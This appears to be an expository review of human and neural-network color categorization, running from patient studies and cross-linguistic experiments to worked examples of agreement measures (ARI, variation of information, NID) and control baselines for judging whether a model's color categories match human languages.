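In 2014 a stroke left a man known as RDS unable to name most colors, though he could still see them. In *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming*, Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues (2019) asked him to name 34 patches three times each. He named 83% of the black, white and gray ones correctly but 34% of the others, compared with 93% for people of similar age and background. He often worked out an answer from a familiar object, reasoning, for instance, that a patch was the color of blood and so must be red.

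To test categorization without words, the researchers showed RDS two discs, each with two colors, and asked which disc had both colors from the same category. For example, one disc might have two blues and the other a brown and a red. He was right on 80% of the trials with chromatic colors, where guessing would give 50%. Matched controls scored 90%, a small but significant difference. When the researchers said a color name aloud and asked which of the same discs contained that color, he scored 76% and the controls 99%.

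RDS did not seem to rely on what was left of his color vocabulary to sort the discs. If he had, he should have sorted correctly more often on the displays where he had also understood the color name, but Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues found no such link (p = 0.75). Brain scans suggested that the stroke had destroyed color areas in his left hemisphere and disconnected those in his right hemisphere from the language system.

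An adult can therefore sort colors into categories with little access to their names. He had used color words for decades before the stroke, however, so the case doesn't show how he learned the categories. Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues (2025), in *Categorical Color Perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, describe an earlier patient, LEW, who could neither name colors nor deliberately sort them. Yet when he had to pick the odd one out of several colors, his choices followed category rather than perceptual distance.

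### Russian blues

Russian has no single word for blue, so speakers have to choose between "goluboy" for lighter blues and "siniy" for darker ones. *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) tested whether this affects how fast people tell blues apart. The study analyzed data from 21 Russian and 21 English speakers. On each trial, a person saw three blue squares and pressed a key to show which of the bottom two was identical to the top one. The task always had a correct answer, and it required almost no memory because all three squares stayed in view.

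The blues came from a series of 20, running from light to dark. After the main task, each Russian speaker divided the series into "goluboy" and "siniy", and each English speaker divided it into "light blue" and "dark blue". The two groups put the boundary in nearly the same place, at an average position of 8.7 for Russian speakers and 8.6 for English speakers. The researchers could then compare pairs that crossed a person's own boundary with pairs that didn't.

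People did the task under three conditions: with nothing else to do, while remembering a pattern of black squares in a grid, and while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number. The grid and the number were equally hard to remember, but only the number occupied verbal memory. The average response times for blues two steps apart in the series, in milliseconds, were as follows.

| Second task | Russian, across boundary | Russian, same side | English, across boundary | English, same side |
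|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Grid pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster across the boundary without a second task. The advantage remained while they remembered a grid but disappeared while they rehearsed digits. English speakers had no significant advantage in any condition. Neither group had an advantage for blues four steps apart, which were easier to distinguish.

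Uneven spacing of the blues can't easily explain this result, because both groups saw the same colors and put the boundary in the same place. However, with no second task, Russian speakers were less accurate with blues from opposite sides of the boundary than with blues from the same side (87% against 93%), so they may have been trading accuracy for speed. Winawer and colleagues ran two further analyses and concluded that this could not explain the difference between the groups.

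Winawer and colleagues infer that Russian speakers use words while they make the judgment, since rehearsing digits removed their advantage. If years of speaking Russian had permanently sharpened their vision around this boundary, the advantage should have remained. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites the result to support the broader idea that learning words alters the senses, which this experiment did not establish.

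The effect of verbal memory also varies between tasks. In *Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language*, Sun, Gao and Zhang (2019) had people follow moving colored objects. Memorizing eight digits did not reduce the category effect, but memorizing color words did. An effect that persists during a digit task may therefore still depend on words.

Vision models trained on captions differ from Russian speakers in this respect because they can embed an image with no text present. If such a model separates light from dark blue more than it separates other blues, the separation is a lasting feature of the model rather than an effect of words at the time of judgment. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compared "Russian" and "English" versions of a simulated network. Shades of blue differed more in the Russian version (11.93 versus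 7.92 on the network's measure of dissimilarity), while shades of green differed equally in both.

### The right visual field

What people see to the right of their gaze goes first to the left hemisphere, which handles most language. In 2006 and 2007, two teams reported that people found an odd-colored target faster when its color came from a different category than the colors around it, and that this advantage was larger when the target was on the right. That difference, if real, would tie the category effect closely to language. Winawer and colleagues cited both reports in support of their own conclusion.

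Later experiments did not confirm it. Wakui and colleagues call the evidence fragile, citing experiments by Brown and colleagues in 2011 and Suegami and colleagues in 2014 that flashed the colors too briefly for eye movements and found no difference between the sides. In their own search experiments, Wakui and colleagues also found no significant difference, and the one near-significant trend was in the opposite direction. They did not control eye movements, so their result is weaker than the earlier two. Kuriki and colleagues also found no significant difference between the hemispheres in adults. RDS, who was blind on his right side and processed color only in his right hemisphere, could still sort colors.

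The failed replications remove one argument that language plays a role, but they do not undermine the category effect itself. People still find a target faster when it comes from another category, whichever side it appears on.

### Search times in Namibia and Britain

Wakui and colleagues compared Himba speakers in Namibia with British English speakers on two color boundaries. The boundary between green and blue now exists in both languages, because the Himba have recently adopted a separate word for green. The boundary between "serandu" (reds and many pinks) and "burou" (blues and some purples) exists only in Himba. English speakers use several names for the colors in this range, including blue, lilac, purple and pink. Each person saw a ring of 12 squares, 11 of them identical, and reported whether the odd one was on the left or the right.

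For green and blue, 43 Himba and 28 British participants together took 0.90 seconds to find the odd square when it was across the color boundary from the others, and 1.01 seconds when it was on the same side. The two groups did not differ significantly. Because both languages have this boundary, and the eye is especially sensitive there, the result can't separate the effect of language from that of vision.

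The Himba boundary is a better test. Himba speakers took 0.803 seconds when the two colors were on opposite sides of it and 0.850 when both were on the same side, a difference of 47 milliseconds. For 43 other British participants, the times were 0.550 and 0.566, a difference of 16 milliseconds. English speakers would probably have given the two colors different names in every pair, so naming alone should make no difference for them. The 16 milliseconds therefore suggest that the pairs across the boundary were slightly easier to tell apart. The Himba were also slower overall, which could enlarge any difference, but theirs was still about twice as large as a share of the same-side time (5.5% against 2.8%). The gap between the groups also remained when Wakui and colleagues compared nine people from each with similar speeds. Language seems to contribute something, though less than the 47 milliseconds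 alone would suggest.

*Language and Color Perception* summarizes a similar result for Korean. Korean speakers, but not English speakers, showed category effects for color terms that English lacks, even though both groups could detect equally small color differences.

### How firmly people hold a boundary

Experiments on pigeons suggested that color boundaries can be quite stable. Researchers trained pigeons to match colors to samples and noted where the birds switched from one sample to the next. When they repeated the training with different colors, the birds switched in nearly the same places. Aizenman and colleagues adapted this method for people in the virtual-reality game with colored sabers. The blue-green and pink-purple boundaries each moved about half as far as the range of colors did.

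The researchers ruled out two explanations for the shift. One was that people were trying to use both sabers equally often, but the boundary still shifted when the numbers of cubes were balanced. The other was that people were matching each cube directly to the sabers, which had changed color along with the range, but the boundary also shifted when the sabers stayed the same and no cube matched them exactly.

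In the last experiment, ten people sorted colors that were all green. English has no category boundary there, yet people still switched sabers at a measurable point. When the range of colors shifted, that point moved partway with it, as the others had. A two-way choice therefore produces a "boundary" even within a single category. People made nearly one choice per second, which may have encouraged them to compare hues rather than think about categories. The result doesn't show that boundaries are equally movable when people name colors at their own pace.

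### What a tester can assume

*Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* tested six color boundaries around the hue circle by asking seven people which of two pairs of colors differed more. After a correction for how well people can detect small differences, sensitivity peaked at the pink-orange, orange-yellow, yellow-green and green-blue boundaries. It did not peak between blue and purple, though the correction may have hidden a peak there. The peaks show an effect beyond naming, but that effect may still depend on language, since all the participants had color words.

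| Boundary | Evidence from infants and monkeys | Evidence from adults, beyond naming |
|---|---|---|
| Green-blue | Found in infants; not in macaques or baboons | Faster search in Himba and British speakers, but category effects often vanish when colors are equally easy to distinguish |
| Others among red, yellow, green, blue and purple | Found in infants at one lightness; not in macaques, who saw no good red or yellow | A sensitivity peak at yellow-green, but none at blue-purple |
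| Boundaries of pink, orange and brown | Pink and brown untested in infants; no shared pink or orange in macaques | Sensitivity peaks at pink-orange and orange-yellow |
| Light-dark blue in Russian | None | Faster discrimination in Russian speakers only, and not while they rehearse digits |
| "Serandu"-"burou" in Himba | None | A larger search advantage in Himba than in British speakers |

Infants seem to separate red, yellow, green, blue and purple, so it is reasonable to test whether a network trained without words does too. Given the macaque results, testers cannot safely assume that every good visual system will. The evidence suggests that the Russian and Himba boundaries come from language, so a network trained without words has no perceptual defect if it lacks them.

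None of this evidence places a boundary at an exact hue, so the tester should repeat the measurement with a shifted range of colors, as de Vries and colleagues did with a network by shifting the bands of hue on which they trained it. Including a range from inside one category, such as all greens, also helps. If the readout shows an equally sharp boundary there, it may also have produced the boundary between green and blue.

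## Scoring the agreement between two sets of categories

The human standard and the categories read out of a model are both lists that assign each chip to a group. Experimenters compare the lists with a formula, and their choice of formula can make the same model look close to people or far from them.

In an invented example, eight chips lie in a row from green to blue. Speakers of a language call chips 1 to 4 green and chips 5 to 8 blue. A model puts chips 1 to 5 in one group and chips 6 to 8 in another, so its boundary lies one chip closer to the blue end.

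| | Model's group 1 | Model's group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 8 |

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of chips named alike. When a model has groups but no words, the experimenter pairs each group with a color term in whichever way produces the most matches. If n(k) is the number of chips that fall under both term k and its paired group, and N is the number of all chips, then

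share = Σ(k) n(k) / N.

Here the share is (4 + 3)/8 = 0.875. An engineer who wants to know how often the labels "green" and "blue" will be right on these chips needs this number. But a model that makes no distinctions can also score high. If a language had one word for seven of the chips and another for the eighth, a model that put all eight in a single group would also score 0.875.

The adjusted Rand index is calculated from pairs of chips, so it doesn't require matching groups to names. Two systems agree on a pair if both put the two chips together or both keep them apart. Eight chips make 28 pairs. Chip 5, the misplaced one, belongs to seven of them, and the systems disagree on all seven because the language separates chip 5 from chips 1 to 4 and groups it with chips 6 to 8, while the model does the reverse. They agree on the other 21 pairs, which gives a plain Rand index of 21/28, or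 0.75.

The plain index is hard to interpret because unrelated systems also agree on many pairs. Two unrelated divisions of the 330-chip Munsell chart into ten equal groups would agree on about 82% of pairs, mostly because both keep most chips apart. The adjusted index removes the agreement expected by chance. Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, writes it as

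ARI = (T − AB/M) / (½(A + B) − AB/M),

where A is the number of pairs that the language puts together, B the number that the model puts together, T the number that both put together, and M the number of all pairs. In the example, A = 6 + 6 = 12, B = 10 + 3 = 13, T = 6 + 3 = 9 and M = 28. Chance alone would give AB/M = 5.57 shared pairs, so

ARI = (9 − 5.57) / (12.5 − 5.57) = 0.49.

The score drops from 0.875 to 0.49 partly because one misplaced chip in eight causes disagreement on a quarter of the pairs, and partly because the index corrects for chance. Chance alone would produce agreement on about half the pairs, so 0.75 is only about halfway from chance to a perfect match. An ARI of 0.49 therefore doesn't mean that the model gets half the colors wrong. The index is useful for comparing systems that share no vocabulary, such as English and Russian, or a language and a network trained without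 words.

Variation of information also works without matching names. It measures how much uncertainty remains about a chip's category in one system when one knows its category in the other, and adds the two directions:

VI(L, G) = H(L | G) + H(G | L).

L is the language's division and G the model's. H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits; one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A chip in the model's group of three is certainly blue. A chip in the group of five has four-to-one odds of being green, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The average over all eight chips is 0.45 bits. In the other direction, a green chip is certainly in the group of five, while a blue one has a one in four chance of being there (0.81 bits), for an average of 0.41 bits. The total is 0.86 bits, where 0 would be a perfect match.

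The normalized information distance (NID) puts the same comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

NID = 1 − I(L; G) / max(H(L), H(G)).

The mutual information, I(L; G), is how much knowing one system reduces uncertainty about the other, here 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 bits. The larger of the two entropies is 1 bit, so the distance (NID) is 0.45 and the similarity, 1 − NID, is 0.55. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2010) examines which of these measures are true distances. NID is one, so the distance between two systems is never greater than the sum of their distances from a third. A model at 0.2 from English must therefore be at least 0.3 from any language that is 0.5 from English.

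The measures can rank models differently. The next table scores five models against the same language, with four green and four blue chips.

| What the model does with the eight chips | Share alike | ARI | 1 − NID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the boundary by one chip | 0.875 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Keeps the boundary but splits the blues into two pairs | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Puts chip 8, the bluest, with the greens | 0.875 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
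| Puts all the chips in one group | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts odd chips in one group and even chips in another | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0 |

The model that splits the blues into two groups never mixes a green with a blue. It still has a lower share than the model that does, because "blue" can be paired with only one of the two groups. The other two measures penalize the extra split less than the misplaced chip. Which error is worse depends on what the comparison is for, so the experimenter should choose the measure before seeing the scores.

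### What to compare a score with

An adjusted Rand index of 0 is the average score expected by chance. As *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) explains, the usual correction assumes that chips fall at random into groups of the observed sizes, but other assumptions are possible. Individual random groupings can also score well above 0. With eight chips, one in seven random groupings into five and three scores 0.49, as high as the model in the example. If the experimenter pairs groups with names after seeing the data, these random groupings match the language's names for an average of 66% of the chips.

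Real systems rarely scatter a category over the chart, because they tend to treat neighboring colors alike. Cutting the row of eight chips at a random point gives an average ARI of 0.33 rather than 0. A model could score 0.33 just by keeping neighbors together, even if it had no tendency to put its boundary where people do. A stricter baseline is to rotate the model's categories around the hue circle, as Kay and Regier did with languages.

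The realistic maximum for a model's score is the score that people reach against one another. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 vision-language models on the colors that people associate with 100 words. It treats zero error as unrealistic because people's own associations vary, so it compares the models with a human baseline. Many of the models still had larger errors than people did. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, the chips as color codes. GPT-4's English names scored 0.59 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect score. That is about four fifths of the 0.73 to 0.75 that two groups of English speakers scored against each other.

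The human ceiling for a model's score has to come from the same kind of comparison as the score itself. Suppose each speaker gives the majority name for 80% of chips. Two speakers will then agree on 64 to 68% of chips, if their departures from the majority are independent. A model that gives the majority name for 75% of chips would score above the agreement between two speakers but below the 80% that an average speaker scores against the majority.

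Brown and Lindsey (2023), in *The color communication game*, measured how much information is lost when one person names a color for another. One person named 30 color samples, and another saw each name and picked the sample it seemed to mean. The researchers calculated the mutual information between pairs of people from the names they used. For both English and Somali speakers, it was about 1.7 bits below the maximum their number of color words allowed, which is equivalent to tripling the number of samples a name could refer to. When people interpreted their own earlier names, mutual information was only slightly below the maximum, so most of the loss came from differences between speakers.

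The players nevertheless picked the right sample more often than their naming data predicted. English speakers used 19 different terms for one group of teal samples, but their partners still chose appropriately. A ceiling based only on identical words would be too low for such colors, so a model could reach it too easily. Measures that ignore names avoid this problem when the two speakers group the samples the same way.

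### Distance between languages

A model that falls short of the English ceiling may still divide colors as some other language does. The distance between human languages provides a scale for judging this. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, used that distance to judge color systems that people had developed in the laboratory. Each participant saw some color chips with invented names, then named all 330 chips, and a sample of those answers became the examples for the next participant. The researchers ran 20 chains of 13 people, and each chain began with random names.

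Xu and colleagues judged whether a variation of information was low by comparing it with the average distance between pairs of languages in the World Color Survey. From the fourth participant onward, the laboratory systems were not significantly further from the survey's languages, on average, than those languages were from one another. The systems were much further from English speakers' categories than English speakers' categories were from one another, even though all the participants spoke English.

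The two distances give three possible results for a model. If its categories are as close to English speakers' categories as those speakers' are to one another, they could be an English speaker's. If they are further away but within the usual distance between languages, the model differs from English about as much as another language might. If they are further from every surveyed language than those languages usually are from one another, the model is outside the human range.

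Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, had 39 language models name the 330 chips and scored them with 1 − NID. At least two models that matched English poorly, Olmo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, produced maps that resembled Mayoruna, a language in the survey. If they had been compared only with English, they would have looked like failures. The resemblance is only suggestive, since with 110 languages to compare against, one may match by chance.

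A model's distance from a single language can't establish that the model is inside the human range, because it doesn't show in which direction they differ. Suppose that one language divides the eight chips after chip 4 and another after chip 5, while a model divides them after chip 3. The two languages are 0.86 bits apart, and the model is also 0.86 bits from the first language but 1.21 bits from the second. The maximum distance also grows with the number of terms. According to *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014), variation of information can reach twice the logarithm of the larger number of categories. That is 2 bits for two systems of two terms and 6.9 bits for two systems of eleven, so a model should be compared with languages that have about as many terms as it has groups.

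### How scoring goes wrong

Forcing a model into a preset number of categories can create a match. If a model's embeddings of the eight chips are evenly spaced, with no boundary anywhere, a clustering algorithm set to find two groups will still cut the row in the middle and score a perfect 1 against the language. Asking for three groups exposes the error, because the algorithm then cuts the even row in two other places. If the embeddings had a pronounced boundary in the middle, that cut would stay and only one side would split. Asking for four groups would not expose the error, because dividing the even row into four pairs keeps the middle cut.

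A preset list of names can hide a mismatch in the same way. Imel and Zaslavsky limited their models to 14 English terms, which did not include "turquoise" or "teal". The list in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* did include "turquoise", which was the most common answer for 46 chips from GPT-4 and for 15 from people. If the list had left that word out, GPT-4 would have had to call those chips something else, and its oversized category would not have appeared.

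Scoring only prototypical chips leaves out the colors where systems differ. Without chips 4 and 5, the model in the example agrees with the language on all six remaining chips and scores 1 on every measure of similarity. If the score falls steadily as the experimenter adds chips that people agree on less, that is a sign of this problem. The vision-language models that agreed with people less on the full chart than on typical chips may be an example.

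Scores based on counting pairs give large categories most of the weight. A category of 60 chips contains 1,770 pairs and one of 20 chips contains 190, so a category with three times as many chips counts about nine times as much. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) shows that the adjusted Rand index is a weighted average of scores for the separate categories, in which the large ones dominate. Igali and Shamoi note that green can cover much more of color space than yellow, so a model could have no yellow category and still score well.

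Gates constructs three comparisons, each with 100 items in categories of 60, 20 and 20. All three score 0.342 on the adjusted Rand index, but their information-based similarity scores are 0.22, 0.39 and 0.60. In the comparison that scores 0.22, all three categories match loosely, and 69 items agree. In the one that scores 0.60, one small category matches perfectly, but the other is absorbed into the largest group, and only 60 items agree. So an information measure is more sensitive to small categories, but a higher value doesn't mean that more chips have the right name. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, say that there is little guidance on choosing between the two families and that people often report both. For colors, a separate score for each category would also show which ones match poorly.

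Treating soft boundaries as hard makes scores unstable. Suppose 14 of 25 speakers call chip 5 "blue" and 11 call it "green". The majority name is "blue", and the model's ARI is 0.49. If two of the 14 had said "green", the majority would have changed and the same model would have scored 1. Resampling the speakers reveals this instability, because the score jumps between a few values.

The alternative is to represent each chip by the share of speakers who used each name, as Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) do in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*. They compare systems with a version of NID that accepts such shares, and used it to test a theory that languages balance how much their color words convey against how complex the system is. The theory's predicted systems differed from the real languages by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.47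 for a rival theory's. *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) extends the adjusted Rand index to graded categories in a similar way.

All three basic measures also ignore how far apart colors are. In the table of five models, moving chip 5 into the greens changes each score by the same amount as moving chip 8, though chip 5 is next to the boundary and chip 8 is the bluest. Vejdemo-Johansson, Vejdemo and Ek (2014), in *Comparing Distributions of Color Words*, found the same fault in comparisons of single words. They ranked the color words of Amuzgo, a language in the World Color Survey, by their similarity to one common word, "cachii". Under a correlation that ignored color distance, words for adjacent colors came 7th, 12th, 13th and 18th, while words for remote colors came 10th, 17th and 20th.

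Earth mover's distance corrects this. It treats each word's uses as a pile of earth on the chart and calculates the least work needed to turn one pile into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance in CIELAB. Under this measure, the adjacent words ranked 4th, 5th, 12th and 13th, and the remote ones 17th, 18th and 20th. Comparing about 2,300 words with one another took a week of computing in 2014, but comparing one model's categories with a language's requires far fewer calculations.

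## Ruling out simpler explanations of a match

A model's categories can closely match a language's without the model having learned anything specific to people. Perceived colors are unevenly spread, so procedures that group similar colors tend to put boundaries in some places more than others. The photographs a model trains on show many of the objects people talk about. Languages and models may also both need to sort many colors under a few labels, and only some ways of doing that work well.

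Testing each of these explanations requires a control, a simple procedure that has the same constraint but uses no human color names. If the control matches the language as well as the model does, the model's score is not evidence that the model shares the speakers' concepts.

### The shape of color space

In CIELAB, the chips of the Munsell chart form an irregular solid that bulges where the most vivid colors lie. If they formed a perfect sphere, every hue would be an equally good place for a boundary. In *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space* (2007), Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed that languages tend to divide the irregular solid in ways that suit its shape.

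Their measure of fit, well-formedness, is high when a system puts similar colors together and keeps dissimilar ones apart. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, set it out as follows. The similarity of two chips x and y that are d units apart in CIELAB is

sim(x, y) = exp(−0.001 d²),

which is 1 for identical chips and falls toward 0 as they get further apart. The system's score is the sum of

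sim(x, y) − ½

over all pairs of chips that share a category. Grouping two chips that are 10 units apart adds 0.40 to the score, while grouping two that are 40 units apart subtracts 0.30. The break-even distance is about 26 units.

Any system with compact categories will do fairly well on this measure. To find out whether a language's boundaries are also in the right places, Regier, Kay and Khetarpal used a rotation test:

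1. Take the language's map of the chart, with one name per chip, and calculate its well-formedness.
2. Shift all the names sideways by some number of columns, so that each colored chip takes the name of another chip of the same lightness. Names pushed off one edge of the chart come back in at the other.
3. Calculate the well-formedness of the shifted map, and repeat for other shifts around the circle.
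4. Compare the scores. Shifting preserves the number of categories and their outlines on the chart but changes which colors they contain. If the real map beats the shifted ones, its boundaries suit the shape of color space.

Rotating the languages' maps lowered their well-formedness. This rotation tests whether the languages fit the color space itself, whereas Kay and Regier's earlier rotation tested whether languages resemble one another.

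The test also works on a match between two systems. Xu and colleagues used it on the color systems that people had developed in their laboratory chains. These systems had moved closer to the languages in the World Color Survey, but perhaps only because people had started giving neighboring chips the same name. If so, rotating the systems should not have affected the match. But they matched the survey significantly worse after a shift of 20 columns, half of the hue circle.

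A model that passes the rotation test may still share nothing with people beyond the shape of color space. A program that clusters chips by CIELAB distance also puts its boundaries in particular places, so rotating them would lower its match with human categories too. The tester therefore has to score such a program alongside the model.

Kågebäck and colleagues made this comparison for color systems that pairs of neural networks had invented in a communication game. For each number of color terms, they also computed the grouping of chips with the highest well-formedness. The average adjusted Rand indices included these:

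| Number of terms | Two human languages | Language and CIELAB clustering | Language and networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The networks' systems were clearly more like human ones than random groupings, which scored 0. But plain clustering matched the languages better than the networks did at every number of terms from three to eleven. The networks' resemblance to human languages is therefore not evidence of anything beyond the shape of the color space, which the networks received as input. Kågebäck and colleagues left a rotation baseline for future work.

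Two human languages also resembled each other more than either resembled the clustering, so the shape of color space doesn't account for everything they share. The shape seems to explain small color systems better than large ones. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal tested systems of up to six categories. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* applied their criterion to larger systems and found mixed results for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory ones for eleven. The shape of color space would therefore be a weaker explanation for a vision model that reproduced all eleven English categories than for one that reproduced a system of five.

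Vision models take RGB pixels as input, so a tester should also cluster the color chips by RGB distance. A network that did little more than pass on its pixel values would match a language about as well as that clustering does.

### The colors in photographs

Some colors are much more common in photographs than others. If a collection of photographs had many leaf greens and sky blues but few colors in between, a program that clustered the pixels would probably separate green from blue at that gap. A network trained on the same photographs might do the same.

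Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, offer a way to look for such groups, and extracting color classes from natural images is one of their three demonstrations. Their method searches for the grouping f that preserves the most information about some target Y while keeping the grouping itself simple:

maximize I(f(X); Y) subject to H(f(X)) ≤ H*.

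X is the thing to be grouped, H(f(X)) is the entropy of the groups, and H* is the limit on that entropy. The program finds the best groupings for many limits at once. Some groupings stand out from their neighbors and tend to persist when the data change slightly. This helps the experimenter avoid fixing the number of categories in advance.

An experimenter would use such a method as a control by applying it to the pixels of the model's own training images. A stronger test would be to retrain the network on the same images with every hue rotated by the same angle. The category boundaries should rotate by that angle if they come from the image colors, and stay where they were if they come from the network's design.

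### Which colors people need to talk about

Photographs also reflect which things people care about. Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, argue that the same concerns shape color words. They measured how precisely a language communicates each color by its surprisal,

S(c) = Σ(w) p(w | c) log₂ [1 / p(c | w)].

Here p(w | c) is the share of speakers who call chip c by the word w, and p(c | w) is the probability a listener assigns to chip c after hearing w. If everyone calls a chip "red" and the word applies equally to four chips, the surprisal is 2 bits, rising to 4 bits if the word applies equally to 16.

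Gibson and colleagues collected names for 80 color chips from speakers of English, Bolivian Spanish and Tsimane'. Average surprisal was 3.80 bits in English, 3.86 in Spanish and 4.88 in Tsimane', so Tsimane' color words are less informative. But in all three languages, and across the languages of the World Color Survey, reds, oranges and yellows had lower surprisal than blues and greens.

The researchers then looked at 20,000 photographs that, according to MIT News, Microsoft had collected and labeled. Foreground objects tended to have warm colors and backgrounds cool ones. Gibson and colleagues concluded that languages are more precise about warm colors because people more often need to talk about warm-colored things.

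They also predicted that color words would be less developed where color is less useful. The Tsimane' used color words less often than the other groups when describing familiar objects, and used them more for artificially colored objects than for natural ones. They also agreed less with one another about the typical colors of familiar things such as grass and bananas. The uncertainty in their answers averaged 1.06 bits, compared with about 0.3 for the other two groups. In industrial societies, many objects differ only in color, which makes color words more useful.

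The shape of color space may explain part of this result too. In *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) replaced each language with an artificial one by clustering the 80 chips in CIELAB into as many groups as the language had terms. These artificial languages were also more precise about warm colors, although no one had ever used them to communicate. When the calculation gave more weight to colors that were common in foreground objects, the average surprisals of real and artificial languages correlated at 0.73. Colors that were more common in foreground objects also tended to be further from gray (r = 0.49), so useful objects may have warm colors because such colors attract attention.

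Zaslavsky and colleagues still found signs of communicative need that clustering could not explain. If a vocabulary conveys as much as it can about colors, the colors in greatest demand should have the lowest surprisal. A plot of −log p(c) against S(c) should then be a straight line with a slope of 1, where p(c) is the demand for a color and S(c) is its surprisal. Demand estimated from foreground objects came close to this line (r = 0.83), while demand inferred from the artificial languages did not (r = 0.32). But the warm-cool difference disappeared when the researchers inferred demand from the real languages' naming data.

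Twomey, Roberts and colleagues also inferred demand from the color vocabularies of 130 languages, and found that demand was 30 times greater for some regions of color space than for others. Demand inferred from color names can't independently explain those names. The foreground data are better evidence because they come from images.

Distinguishing warm colors finely helps a network recognize objects in photographs, since many of the objects are warm-colored. If the network separates reds from oranges better than blues from greens, it may simply have learned from the same scenes as people. MIT News reports that Gibson hopes to study languages of snowy and desert regions, where backgrounds have other colors. The same test is easier to run on a model, because an experimenter could train it on photographs from those regions.

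### Complexity and accuracy

Color words work best when they are informative but not too numerous or intricate. The information bottleneck puts both requirements into one formula. Zaslavsky and colleagues imagine a speaker who has a color in mind, though not exactly, so the intended meaning M is a bell-shaped distribution over similar colors in CIELAB. The speaker chooses a word W, and the listener uses it to infer the color U. The best naming system is the one that minimizes

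I(M; W) − β I(U; W).

The first term is **complexity**, the amount of information the words carry about the speaker's meaning. It is 0 if one word covers everything, and it rises as speakers make more distinctions. The second term contains **accuracy**, the amount of information about the color that the listener gets from the word. The **trade-off parameter** β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth. Accuracy cannot exceed complexity, so when β is 1 or less, no system does better than a single word.

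In an invented example, four equally common colors are in a row, numbered 1 to 4. When speakers have an end color in mind, they give it a probability of 80% and its neighbor 20%. For a middle color, they give it 60% and each neighbor 20%. In one naming system, speakers use one word for colors 1 and 2 and another for 3 and 4. A listener who hears the first word averages the two meanings and gets probabilities of 50%, 40%, 10% and 0% for the four colors. Hearing the word reduces the listener's uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.36 bits, so the system's accuracy is 0.64 bits. The next table compares this system with four others.

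| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Score at β = 2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for 1 and 2, another for 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| One word for 1, another for the rest | 0.81 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| One word for 1 and 3, another for 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Four words | 2 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

At β = 2, cutting the row in the middle is best. Of the five systems, the one with a single word is best at β = 1.2, and the one with four words is best at β = 4. The system that alternates between two words is as complex as the one that cuts the row in the middle, but a listener learns much less from it because each word covers colors that are far apart.

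A system can therefore be efficient largely because it groups neighboring colors. If the four colors formed an evenly spaced circle instead of a row, with the same uncertainty about each, any two words that each covered two neighbors would be equally efficient, wherever the boundaries fell. Some boundaries are more efficient than others only if the colors are unevenly spaced or people need to refer to some of them more often.

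Zaslavsky and colleagues found the β that best fit each language and measured how far the language fell short of the best possible system at that β. They estimated the demand for colors from other languages' naming data, so that a language's own data could not affect its result. The shortfall averaged 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an older theory by Regier, Kemp and Kay, which measures complexity by the number of common color terms. As β rises, categories in the best systems split one after another, much as languages seem to add color terms over time.

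### Networks that invent color words

If human biology caused this efficiency, we would not expect artificial networks to show it. Two teams tested this by having pairs of networks invent color words.

In Kågebäck and colleagues' game, a speaker network received the CIELAB coordinates of a chip, with random noise added, and sent one of up to 50 words. A listener network then picked one of the 330 chips, and both networks earned a higher reward the closer that pick was to the original chip. Across 250 runs, more noise led to smaller vocabularies. For a given number of words, the networks' systems communicated about as well as the survey's languages. But the small systems lacked the distinction between light and dark that small human systems have, and new categories did not appear in the same order as in human languages.

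Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, gave the listener the easier task of choosing which of two chips the speaker had named. The speaker could use 1,024 words, more than enough for every chip to have its own. In all 60 successful runs, the networks still settled on simple systems close to the optimum. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, about the same as in human languages.

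The networks were not perfectly successful, even though more complex systems would have been. In one version of the game, the two chips were always at least as far apart as the median pair on the chart. The most successful pair of networks was right 98.8% of the time with a complexity of 2.68 bits. Chaabouni and colleagues used clustering to build a system that was always right, but it needed 3.75 bits.

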